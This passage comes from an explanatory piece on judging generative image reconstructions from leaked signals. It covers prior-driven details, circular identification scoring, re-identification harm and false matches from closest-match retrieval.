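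Agreement between several samples is weak evidence on its own that a detail came from the signal. In the two-pixel example, samples such as (150, 50), (90, 110) and (60, 140) differ but all add up to 200, correctly showing that only the sum is known. But a generator trained mostly on brown-eyed people may give every sample brown eyes. If the brown eyes also appear when the generator is given a shuffled signal, they come from the prior.

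Identification tests can be circular if the reconstruction and the score use the same features. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite pictures generated from CLIP features, which were identified correctly in about 75% of two-way comparisons when scored by CLIP features but near chance when scored by pixel correlation. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024) uses LPIPS to match reconstructions to a set of candidate pictures, and this test would be safer with a second, unrelated measure.

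### Harm from a partly invented picture

A reconstruction with an invented detail, such as an eyebrow, can still do harm if the rest of the face identifies the person. Hoefler and colleagues' reconstructions from masks led to the right person about 50 times as often as guessing would. This kind of harm depends on real information in the leak, so an identification test can detect it even when SSIM is low.

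A reconstruction can lead to a false accusation even if the leaked activations contain no information. In the same experiment, about three quarters of the reconstructions looked most like somebody else. A program that always returns the closest match will return one even when the right person isn't in the gallery. A better image generator could make the wrong face more persuasive without making it more accurate. This danger is a reason to distrust the picture as evidence, but it is little indication of how much the activations revealed. Before acting on a match, an investigator would need to know how often the same method produces an equally strong match from a shuffled signal.
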